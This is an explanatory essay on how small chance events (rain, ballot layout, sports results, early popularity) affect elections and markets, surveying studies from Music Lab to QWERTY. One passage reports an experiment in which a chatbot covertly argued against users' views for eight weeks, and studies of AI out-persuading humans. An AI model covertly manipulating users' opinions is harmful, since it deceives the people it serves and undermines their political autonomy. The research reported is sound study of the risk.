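Rain provides a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher decides who is exposed to something. Gomez, Hansford and Krause (2007), in *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain*, used records from more than 22,000 weather stations to estimate how much rain and snow fell in each US county during the 14 presidential elections from 1948 to 2000. Each inch of rain above normal lowered turnout by just under 1 per cent, and each inch of snow by almost half a per cent.

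Comparisons of rainfall and turnout can mislead because both drift over the decades, and two drifting quantities often line up by chance. The economists Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2015) tested for this in *Habit Formation in Voting*, using elections from 1952 to 2012. They checked whether turnout also appeared to respond to rain on each of the 28 days around the election, when rain should have no effect. In three simple models it appeared to do so on 14, 5 and 6 of those days, when chance alone should produce one or two. Once they allowed each county its own curved trend, only one false effect remained. Rain on election day still lowered turnout by about 0.05 percentage points per millimetre, or 1.4 points per inch.

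Rain on election day also affects later turnout. A one-point fall in turnout caused by rain lowered turnout at the next presidential election, four years later, by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The three economists explain this by suggesting that voting is a habit that neighbours reinforce in one another. The effect seems to fade over later elections.

Damsbo-Svendsen and Hansen (2023), in *When the election rains out and how bad weather excludes marginal voters*, found 34 studies of rain and turnout around the world, 27 of them similar enough to average. On a simple average, turnout fell 0.82 points per centimetre of rain. The usual method, which gives more weight to more precise studies, puts the average at almost exactly zero, because two very precise studies from Norway and Britain found tiny increases and outweigh all the others combined. Damsbo-Svendsen and Hansen prefer the average without those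 two, a fall of 0.42 points per centimetre. That is about 1.1 points per inch, close to the 2007 figure, but leaving out the two most precise studies is debatable.

Most of the evidence also comes from counties or districts, and the few earlier studies of individual voters tended to find no significant effect. Damsbo-Svendsen and Hansen's own study is an exception. They followed almost the whole Danish electorate, about 4.5 million people, through the local elections of 2013 and 2017, and found that a centimetre of rain lowered a person's chance of voting by 0.95 percentage points. Most of the effect came from heavy rain, and light rain made no difference. Young voters were up to six times as sensitive to rain as others.

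So rain probably keeps some people at home, but it may have the least effect in close elections, where it could matter most. Fraga and Hersh (2011), in *Voting Costs and Voter Turnout in Competitive Elections*, found that rain lowers turnout on average but not in competitive elections, presumably because people vote despite the rain when they think the result is in doubt. Fujiwara and his co-authors found no effect in midterm elections either, except in uncontested races.

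The effect also seems to have shrunk over time. In the same economists' data, it is clear in the early decades but too small to detect in the later ones. One likely reason for any recent decline is that many Americans now vote before Election Day. Barrett (2026), in *Record gas prices greet Election Day voters*, reported that more than 60 million people had voted before the polls opened on 3 November 2026, so rain that day could not have kept them from voting.

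Rain encourages people to switch to early voting. The Journalist's Resource's *Bad weather dampens Election Day turnout* describes a study of North Carolina by the economist Nick Turner, who found that rain cut election-day voting by about a point, but more people voted early or by post at the next election. He estimated that bad weather later raised turnout by almost 2 points. This is the opposite of the lasting fall in turnout that Fujiwara's team found in older data, and it suggests that voters adapt to bad weather when they have another way to vote. Early voting doesn't offset the whole effect, since early voters tend to be older and better educated, and the occasional voters whom rain deters may still wait for election day.

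### Which party the rain helps

Lower turnout changes who wins only if one side loses more votes than the other. Gomez and his co-authors found that the Republican candidate gained about 2.5 percentage points of the vote for each inch of rain above normal and about 0.6 points for each inch of snow. They attributed this to Democrats relying more on occasional voters, who stay home in bad weather.

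They then simulated the 14 elections under two weather scenarios. Bet On It's *Weather and Turn-Out*, a blog post that quotes the results, reports that with no rain or snow anywhere, Bill Clinton would also have won North Carolina in 1992, and Al Gore would have won Florida, and so the presidency, in 2000. In the other scenario, every county had the worst weather it had seen on any of the 14 election days. Richard Nixon would then have gained 106 electoral votes in 1960, 55 more than he needed to beat John F. Kennedy. The Wilson Quarterly's *George Bush and the Rain God* (2007) lists the seven states he would have gained, from New Jersey to New Mexico. No other presidency changed hands in either scenario.

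The 1960 result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes the worst weather in every county on the same day. The 2000 result requires hardly any change, since Florida's margin was only 537 votes, but it assumes that the rain hurt Gore and not Bush, which later researchers have questioned.

Horiuchi and Kang reanalysed the same data and found that lower turnout could not fully explain why rain helps Republicans. About an inch of rain gave Republicans an advantage of roughly 3 points but lowered turnout by only 1, so even if everyone who stayed at home had been a Democrat, that would explain only one point of the three. As shares of all eligible voters, the Democrats lost about 2.1 points and the Republicans gained 1.0. Horiuchi and Kang concluded that at least 1 per cent of voting-age adults switch to the Republican when it rains, perhaps because bad weather lowers people's mood and makes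 them more cautious, so they prefer the candidate who seems safer. Their data cover counties, not individual voters, so they could not observe anyone switching.

Another explanation is that rain is a proxy for something else, such as a lack of sunshine. Concha-Arriagada and Naddeo (2022), in *It's Always Sunny in Politics*, added satellite-based measurements of sunshine to county results from 1948 to 2016. After they accounted for sunshine, rain still lowered turnout but had no detectable effect on how the vote divided. A change from a fairly dull day to a fairly bright one lowered the Republican share by 2.8 per cent relative to the Democratic share. The puzzle remains, because bright weather lowered turnout by only about 1 per cent, and the rest of the effect must come from people changing sides or from different people turning out.

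In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In a tight election, can the weather cast a deciding vote?* (2024), Fujiwara said he thought rain has no partisan effect or slightly helps Democrats. He declined to apply that conclusion to current elections. White voters without a college degree have moved towards the Republicans since 2016, and if they are the ones who stay at home in the rain, any old Republican advantage from rain could have reversed. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody quoted in the article had measured a reversal.

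The amount of rain needed to change a result depends heavily on which of these accounts is right. By the 2007 estimate, the Republican gains 2.5 points per inch of rain and the Democrat loses as much, so an inch moves the margin by 5 points. If an inch of rain only keeps one voter in a hundred at home, and 55 per cent of those who stay home support the same candidate, the margin moves by 0.1 points.

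| Election | Winning margin, per cent of votes | Rain needed if an inch moves the margin by 5 points | Rain needed if an inch moves it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 0.009 | 0.002 inches | 0.09 inches |
| Mississippi, Senate, 2026 (12 November count) | 0.58 | 0.12 inches | 5.8 inches |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 0.86 | 0.17 inches | 8.6 inches |
| Kansas, Senate, 2026 | 5.4 | 1.1 inches | 54 inches |

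The 55 per cent is a guess, the 2007 estimate covers only presidential elections, and rain can change a result only if it helps the side that lost. Still, the last column seems closer to the truth for elections today, and there the weather could plausibly change only the Florida result. Kiowa County Press' *Election day weather and football victories could decide election* (2024) asked whether the weather could influence the 2024 presidential election and answered "most certainly yes", which is a safe claim if it means the weather could shift a few votes.

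Even if rain reliably helped one party, a sneeze a month beforehand would not, because it could only change which elections were wet.

### Ballots that mislead and ballots that don't

A ballot's layout also reaches many voters at once, but which candidates it helps or hurts can be predictable. In Palm Beach County, Florida, in 2000, the presidential candidates' names ran down two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. George W. Bush was first on the left-hand page and had the first hole. Al Gore was second on that page but had the third hole. The second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan, the candidate of the small Reform Party, whose name was at the top of the right-hand page.

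The political scientist Jonathan Wand and five co-authors examined the result in *The Butterfly Did It*, published in 2001. Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of votes for Buchanan among the more than 3,000 US counties where he was on the ballot. The excess does not seem to reflect greater support for him there, because his share was four times as high on election-day ballots as on postal ballots, which used a different layout. No other county in Florida showed a significant gap of that kind. His election-day votes also tended to come from Democratic precincts, and from people who chose the Democrat for the Senate on the same ballot.

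Wand and his co-authors concluded that more than 2,000 Democrats had voted for Buchanan by mistake, nearly four times Bush's margin of victory. This is much better evidence than the rain simulations, because the postal ballots show how people in the same county voted without the confusing layout. It is hard to find a clearer case of a minor decision determining who became president. The decision also shifted the odds, because the layout was far more likely to take votes from Gore than from Bush. The same mistake would not have changed the result in a state that Gore had won or lost by 2 points.

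Ballot order is a more common quirk, and California has in effect been running an experiment on it since 1975. For statewide offices, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, list the candidates in that order, and rotate the list so that the top name changes from one legislative district to the next. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai's 2008 paper on this lottery compared candidates' results across districts in elections from 1978 to 2002.

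In general elections, being listed first on the ballot made no detectable difference to Democrats or Republicans and helped only minor-party candidates. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, major-party candidates gained 1 to 3 percentage points from being first, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote. In nonpartisan races, where the ballot gives no party label, the gain was about 3 points.

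Ho and Imai's results suggest that ballot order has little effect when candidates have party labels, because voters who already know which party they support will find its candidate anywhere on the list. Voters are more likely to choose the first name when the names are unfamiliar and have no labels. Ballot order could still affect a general election by changing who wins a close primary. California largely prevents this in statewide races by rotating the order, so every candidate gets a turn at the top and the advantages roughly cancel.

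### Football and sharks

In 2010 the political scientists Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that college football results affect elections. When the local team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent's party received an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote in presidential, Senate and governors' races. The idea is that a win puts people in a good mood and they give the government some of the credit.

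The researchers checked that games played after the election had no effect on the vote. They used betting odds to separate surprising wins from expected ones, because only a surprise is close to random. In a survey during a basketball tournament, surprising results also affected approval of the president.

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes reassessed the football result in 2015 and concluded that it was probably a false positive, a chance pattern that looks like an effect. They tested what else should be true if football really moved votes. A good mood should help every incumbent on the ballot, so in a county with a Democratic senator and a Republican governor, both should gain from the same win, but they found no such effect. The apparent effect should also have been larger where people cared more about college football, but it was larger where they cared less. It was just as strong when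 the incumbent was not running again and in parts of the state far from the team's home. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect.

These tests are persuasive because they don't depend on finding a mistake in the original paper. Fowler and Montagnes thought it contained none. If many researchers look for surprising influences on elections, some will find an apparent one by chance even with good methods, and journals are more likely to publish those results than the failed searches. The two sides were still exchanging papers about the question in 2022.

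In 2002 Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels presented a study of how shark attacks affected a presidential election. The attacks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 and emptied the beach resorts. Achen and Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about 3 points in the state's beach counties that November. No president can control sharks, so the result seemed to show that voters blame whoever is in charge for any misfortune.

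In 2018, Fowler and Andrew Hall published a study of every fatal shark attack in US history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey estimate shrank when they changed the statistical model in reasonable ways, and a separate finding about beach towns shrank when they corrected for changes in town boundaries. When they applied the original method to states and elections without shark attacks, it often produced effects of a similar size.

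Achen and Bartels had made the same argument about floods and droughts. The Dish's *Obama Should Pray For Rain* (2012) quotes Bartels as saying that voters punish the president's party when their state has been too wet or too dry, and that Gore received about 2.8 million fewer votes in 2000 than he would have under ideal conditions. The post expresses doubt about this. The comparison with ideal conditions also exaggerates what any one change in the weather could do, since no country has perfect weather everywhere and Gore would have lost many of those votes in an ordinary year too. Droughts are not trivial events either, because they cost farmers money and voters may reasonably ask how the government responded.

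### Why there can't be many large trivial causes

Fowler's work challenges these findings one at a time. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt that they can all be true. The title compares large effects on a single outcome, such as how people vote, to piranhas in one tank, where many would soon become far fewer.

The argument starts from correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 (or −1) for a perfect one. The square of a cause's correlation with an outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that the cause accounts for. If the causes are uncorrelated with one another, their shares add up to at most 1. So if p uncorrelated causes each have a correlation of at least t with the outcome, p × t² is at most 1, and t is at most 1/√p. That limit is 0.5 for four causes and 0.1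 for a hundred.

If the incumbent's vote share in counties with a big college football team has a standard deviation of 5 points from all causes, and the team wins half its games, then a football effect of 1.61 points implies a correlation of about 0.16 between winning and the incumbent's share. At most 38 independent causes of that size could exist, even if the economy, the candidates and everything else had no effect. Football, sharks, hormones and the other small influences that researchers have proposed would quickly reach this limit if they were all real.

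Tosh and colleagues give an example from psychology. A famous 1996 experiment found that students walked 13 per cent more slowly after working with words related to old age, but later attempts failed to reproduce the result. If 100 unnoticed influences of that size existed, each present half the time and independent of the rest, a person's walking speed could easily change by a factor of 1.8 from one occasion to the next. People's walking speeds don't vary that much, so most of the influences must be much smaller, or there must be far fewer of them.

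The bound loosens if the causes are correlated, because their squared correlations with the vote can then add up to as much as the largest eigenvalue of the causes' correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is 1 when the causes are uncorrelated and rises to p, the number of causes, when they are perfectly correlated. Income, education and type of neighbourhood can all predict votes strongly because they overlap. Shark attacks and football scores don't overlap, so the bound stays tight for them.

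The causes could also interact. A football defeat might hurt the incumbent after a shark attack but help otherwise, so the effects could be large without their averages adding up to an impossible total. But nobody could rely on them, because an effect of 13 per cent in one experiment might be 18 per cent in the opposite direction in another. Tosh and colleagues contrast this with what they call the "button-pushing" model of social science, in which doing A predictably produces B.

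The piranha theorems limit how far trivial events can shift the odds, but not how often such events change results. Whether a long sum is odd or even, for example, depends on every number in it. Yet if each number is independently as likely to be odd as even, none of them is correlated with the result, so a thousand such causes could coexist without breaking the theorems' bound. The piranha argument therefore counts against trivial events that reliably help one party, but not against the butterfly effect in general.

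Rare events can also have large local effects without violating the bound. If something happens in one county in a thousand and moves the vote there by 5 points, its correlation with results across all counties is only about 0.03, because almost every county is unaffected. The effect of Palm Beach's ballot is therefore easily compatible with the bound. Tosh and colleagues also say that their theorems don't apply directly to data, and that they cast suspicion on the general picture without disproving any particular finding. The piranha argument is thus a reason to expect small effects before looking, but settling individual cases still requires studies such as Fowler's.

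### Campaigns, chatbots and party loyalty

Unlike the weather, political campaigns are designed to change votes, so their effects are a useful guide to how easily voters are swayed. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, through visits, calls and letters for example, and left others alone for comparison. They also ran nine new experiments. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero in both sets.

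They found two exceptions. Contact changed some votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. It also changed opinions when campaigns reached people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded before the vote. Persuasion worked better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. Ho and Imai found a similar pattern for ballot order. By a general election, most voters have a party and have heard its case, so a further push has almost no effect.

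These results make the partisan effect of rain harder to believe. If a campaign worker arguing for a candidate at the door changes almost nobody's vote, it would be odd for rain to make one adult in a hundred change sides.

The field experiments show that campaign contact rarely moves many voters, but an average effect of zero does not rule out effects large enough to decide a very close election. If a campaign contacted 600,000 people in Florida and switched one vote in a thousand from one candidate to the other, those 600 votes would shift the margin by 1,200, more than twice Bush's lead. An experiment that simply compared the votes of two groups would need about four million people in each group to detect an effect that small.

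AI systems may be more persuasive than the people campaigns employ. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is easier to win than a changed vote, though, and people can donate to a cause without abandoning their party.

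In November 2026 Yamil Velez, Semra Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment that comes closer to testing a small, unnoticed influence. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

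The gap suggests that persuasion depends on whether people attend to an argument, and that a slight bias running through weeks of ordinary conversation has little effect. The 21-point shift is harder to compare with Kalla and Broockman's estimates of zero, because it concerns a policy and not a candidate. Many people hold loose opinions on a policy and have no party loyalty to defend. Opinions that move so far in one conversation may also move back, as they did in the field experiments.

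Even the 1 point could matter if a chatbot pushed all its users the same way. That would be a shared shock, which no canvasser can cause. If a million voters in a state used the same chatbot and 1 per cent of them switched to the other main party, the margin would move by 20,000 votes, more than enough to reverse the Mississippi Senate race of 2026. But people who change their minds about one economic policy will usually vote for the same party as before, so the effect on the election would probably be much smaller.

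## How early luck decides which products and opinions win

In the coin-toss model of an election, voters decide independently, so most small differences cancel. But many choices depend on what other people have chosen. People download songs that others have downloaded, buy the video recorder that plays their friends' tapes, and take up opinions their party already holds. Each choice makes similar choices more likely, and this positive feedback can turn a small early lead into a large one.

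### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of positive feedback is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability two thirds.

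The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, because one more ball hardly changes the share once the urn holds many. Luck determines where it settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Somebody who saw only the finished urn, at 90 per cent red, might look for whatever made red so successful, but red had no advantage at the start.

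The average final share, though, is predictable. If r of the urn's n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n. The expected number of red balls is then r + r/n out of n + 1, which is still a share of r/n. The same holds for every later draw, so the expected final share of red equals its current share. Adding a red ball to an urn with one of each colour raises that expected share from 50 to about 67 per cent. In an urn with 50 of each, it raises the share from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

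| Balls of each colour at the start | Typical variation in the final red share | Expected final red share after adding one red ball | Chance that red then ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 points | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 15 points | 55% | 62% |
| 50 | 5 points | 50.5% | 54% |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 50.05% | 51% |

Adding a red ball to the urn predictably favours red. A sneeze by the person drawing can change which ball they pick, but it amounts to a fresh draw and favours neither colour. Early on, a fresh draw matters just as much as an added ball. With one ball of each colour, red's expected final share is 67 per cent if the first draw is red and 33 per cent if it is blue. With 50 of each, the next draw changes the expected share by only 1 point. If the sneeze also changes every later draw, the final share typically ends up about 7 points from where it would have been.

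### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur used a similar idea to explain how one technology drives out another, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote it, the argument challenged orthodox economics so strongly that publishing it took six years and 14 rewrites.

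*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents a model in which buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology's usefulness also depends on how many people have already adopted it. In the three cases below, a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 units.

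With constant returns, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer, regardless of what earlier buyers chose. A's lead varies randomly, as in a series of coin tosses, and its typical size grows roughly with the square root of the number of buyers. Small events therefore average out, and A's share of the market tends to one half.

With diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology worth 1 unit less to the next buyer, perhaps because the best sites for it fill up. Once A leads by 11, even buyers who would otherwise prefer A choose B, so the lead can never exceed 11. Each technology's share approaches one half even more reliably.

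With increasing returns, each buyer makes a technology worth 1 unit more to later buyers, for example because more users attract more repair shops and accessories. Once technology A leads technology B by 11 buyers, even people who prefer B choose A, so A's lead grows without end. This is lock-in, the stage at which switching to the alternative has become too costly or unlikely. One technology or the other reaches it after an average of 121 buyers (11 squared).

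A's chance of winning is 55 per cent if it happens to be one buyer ahead at the start, 73 per cent if it is five ahead and 95 per cent if it is ten ahead. This kind of market therefore amplifies small events for the first hundred or so sales, but after lock-in a single buyer's choice no longer affects the outcome.

The even split between the two kinds of buyer matters. If more people naturally prefer A, adoption drifts steadily toward A, and B wins only if the random order of arrivals outweighs that drift. How often this happens depends on how soon lock-in comes.

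| Buyers who naturally prefer A | Chance that B wins if a lead of 3 locks the market in | If it takes a lead of 11 | If it takes a lead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 39% | 12% |
| 55% | 35% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 23% | 1% | practically zero |

So early luck decides the winner when the options are nearly equal in appeal or when feedback is very strong. It seldom does otherwise.

Arthur also concluded that the winning technology need not be the better one, and one of his examples involves no luck. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everybody chooses A. If 30 people had adopted B instead, it would have been just as good as A, and with more adopters it would have been better, but no buyer wants to go first and get only 4. Whether an outcome was accidental is therefore a separate question from whether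 it was good, though debates about lock-in often confuse the two.

Railways are a real case of increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the lines it connects with use the same one. Such lock-in isn't always permanent. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although most of its cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, suggests that this mismatch helped bring about the switch to the right. The government could move everyone on the same day, which no driver could have done alone. This is consistent with Arthur's argument that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo a lock-in, because Sweden made the switch compulsory instead.

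### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun the history of railways to see whether another gauge would have won. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a market small enough to run many times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that neither a student-radio DJ nor the music editor of a website for teenagers recognised. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through the website for teenagers, to listen to songs, rate them and download any they liked.

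In each of two experiments, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly split the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group, whose members couldn't see what others had chosen.

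In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the people who chose alone. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

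The worlds would have disagreed somewhat even without any influence, because the numbers were small. In the first experiment each world recorded about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a handful of early fans could put a song visibly ahead. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the people who had chosen alone into two random halves, measured how far the halves disagreed, and repeated this 1,000 times. The influence worlds disagreed with one another more than the halves did.

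The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Inequality between songs and disagreement between worlds both increased. Because the researchers strengthened the social influence on purpose, this is good evidence that the influence caused the unpredictability.

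Salganik and colleagues inferred that experts fail to predict hits because there are limits to what anyone could predict, however much they knew about the songs. Those limits apply to forecasts made before a song's release. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early in a run, which worked fairly well on data they had not used to build it. Likewise, nobody can predict the urn's final share from the first two balls, but the first hundred give a good idea of it.

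Language models also follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), researchers repeated the Music Lab design with 13 populations of language models, and in most of them stronger influence again made the outcome less predictable. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), communities of 100 AI agents chose among 114 papers. Each community selected about 75 different papers when its agents chose independently, and about 53 when they had information about one another's choices. Seeing what is popular can also narrow what people create. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants picked existing images to build on and then added their own drawings. Those who could see which images were popular preferred to build on those, and the images became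 less diverse.

### Opinions that could have gone to the other party

Most voters are loyal to a party by the time of a general election, so most attempts to persuade them fail. But that loyalty can also amplify an accident that affects which position the party takes. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the Music Lab design to political opinions. Across two experiments, 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans gave their views on statements about 20 subjects the parties did not yet disagree about, such as banning cryptocurrencies.

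The researchers assigned participants at random to ten worlds. In eight of them, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, participants had no such information, and the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. The gap between the parties was more than twice as large in the eight worlds with colored statements, and which party favored a statement varied between worlds. In one world, Democrats supported a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others Republicans supported it and Democrats opposed it.

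On 13 of the 20 subjects, Democrats were the keener party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two influence worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given subject was 49 per cent, about what a coin toss would produce. (The figure of 13 presumably counts only clear reversals, since a rate of 49 per cent implies that at least 17 subjects changed sides somewhere.)

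The first ten people to answer had a lasting effect. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence, which reflects each party's own leanings, correlated at only 0.18. The first ten people therefore account for 45 per cent of the variation in the later gap, and the parties' leanings for 3 per cent. Which ten people came first was a matter of chance, so a small delay could have changed who set a party's line.

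Early luck had somewhat less influence in the second experiment, which prompted participants to think about the statements themselves. They could win 100 dollars by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they had to choose an explanation for the parties' positions before giving their own opinion. Participants went against the trend they had just seen in 38 per cent of their predictions. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the parties' own leanings was 0.69.

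Macy and colleagues accept that deep religious and cultural commitments shape opinions on issues such as abortion. Their results apply to new controversies. Real parties also have leaders, who can set a position without waiting for the first ten members to speak. The researchers mention that ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their minds about wage and price controls after Richard Nixon introduced them in 1971. A small event that changes a leader's choice may therefore matter more than the order in which supporters make up their minds.

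### One false vote

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller push on a real news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, MIT News reported, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one false upvote, one false downvote or neither.

In an experiment that added false votes to comments, the first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than they otherwise would have been. By the end of the experiment, these comments had scores that were 25 per cent higher on average. A false downvote led some readers to downvote the comment too, but others upvoted it to correct what they saw as an unfair rating. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), by one of the three researchers, explains that the two reactions cancelled out, so a false downvote had no lasting effect on the average score.

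A false upvote, unlike a sneeze, shifts the odds in a known direction, which is why people pay for fake ratings. Taylor and his co-authors found little sign that the false votes had merely drawn different people into voting. The same kinds of user became more likely to vote up, so at least part of the effect came from changes of opinion.

The herding effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, information technology and general news. Watts told MIT News that the difference between upvotes and downvotes might reflect the friendliness of this particular site. Readers did not correct false downvotes in a similar test on Reddit, which Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran from September 2013 to January 2014. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes how their program picked the newest post every two minutes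 and, at random, voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. An upvote raised a post's final score by about 11 per cent. A downvote lowered the final scores of posts by about 5 per cent and those of comments by 37 per cent.

### Whether quality wins in the end

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could make a song a hit, using 12,207 participants. They let two Music Lab worlds run normally for a while, then reversed the charts, so the most downloaded song appeared last with the lowest count and the least downloaded appeared first with the highest. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and the market as a whole did not settle into the false order.

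In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued that a worse option keeps its lead only if the share of new people choosing it is at least as large as the share who chose it before. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 per cent of the first arrivals happen to choose it. If the share of later people choosing A is always halfway between 15 per cent and A's share so far, 55 per cent of the next group choose A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75 per cent, and 45 per cent of the group after that choose A. The share keeps falling, and by the time the crowd has grown a hundredfold, it is only about 8 points above 15 per cent.

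The Pólya urn is exactly on the boundary of this condition because the chance of drawing red always equals the share of red, so the effect of early luck never fades. If people respond any less strongly than that, the effect does fade, although this may take a very long time.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six experiments and found that in all of them, people responded too weakly to others' choices to lock in an early lead. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, participants had to say which of three lines matched another. They repeated a wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9 per cent of the time when one person had answered correctly. In another study, telling people that a petition had over a million signatures rather than fewer than 100 raised the proportion willing to sign it from 62 to 67 per cent.

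He also found self-correction in Music Lab itself. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by quality. In the first experiment, where social influence was mild, the correction was nearly complete. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and it would have been about 0.79 if people had ignored one another. The correction was only partial in the second experiment, where songs were sorted by popularity and the influence was strong. The average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 without influence, and in one world the correlation fell.

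Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see how the process ends. He asked 5,068 people to choose between two options in each of seven pairs, including wallpapers, pieces of music and film stars running for president. People who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option between 31 and 41 per cent of the time. Everyone else saw counts that falsely gave that option about 93 per cent of earlier choices. The first 100 of them chose it about half the time, and later ones chose it less often. By the end, the false lead had disappeared in all seven pairs and the better-liked option was ahead.

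In a smaller variant, participants could choose only between the options that two earlier participants had picked, so they had no choice if both had picked the same one. The worse option locked in for two of the seven pairs of options. Van de Rijt concludes that lock-in in real markets usually happens because people never come across the alternative, for instance because shops don't stock it, and that eagerness to copy others is seldom enough to cause it.

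Macy and his co-authors looked for the same self-correction in their data and found none, even though their experiments also ran for weeks. They had designed the experiments to prevent it. Music Lab visitors saw exact download counts, so each download of an unpopular song made it look slightly more popular to the next visitor. Participants in the political experiments learned only which party was ahead, not by how much, so dissenters did not weaken the signal unless there were enough of them to reverse the lead.

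A rough calculation suggests how to reconcile the two results. Suppose people see only which option is ahead, and 40 per cent would choose A without that information. If seeing A ahead persuades another 5 per cent of people, 45 per cent choose it and it eventually loses its lead. If seeing A ahead persuades another 15 per cent, 55 per cent choose it and it can stay ahead indefinitely. In van de Rijt's pairs, influence would have had to add between 9 and 19 percentage points for the less popular option to keep a lead. In the political experiments the parties had started out almost evenly matched, so almost any influence was enough, and it raised the proportion of answers that agreed with the participant's own party from 51 to 62 per cent.

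In all of these experiments, quality means only what people choose when they decide alone. If two songs are equally well liked, quality cannot correct the effects of early luck, and luck may decide which one becomes famous. Van de Rijt does not dispute that influence makes a song's market share hard to predict. His claim about correction covers only the songs' final ranking, and only when they differ in quality. Even then, correction can take longer than most songs remain on sale.

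### What the keyboard can prove

QWERTY, the arrangement of letters on most English keyboards, is the standard example of lock-in. Paul David's 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* made it famous. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed the layout around 1870 for an early typewriter whose metal arms jammed when two neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. The Remington company bought the design and adjusted the layout before its first machines went on sale. Rivals offered other arrangements, including one with D, H, I, A, T, E, N, S, O and R in a single row, because those ten letters could spell most English words.

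David argued that touch-typing then gave everyone a reason to use the same layout. Typists learned the keyboard that most offices had, offices bought the keyboard that most typists knew, and retraining was expensive. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, although better engineering had made jams less of a problem. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. Hardly anyone switched, even though, according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the gains would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

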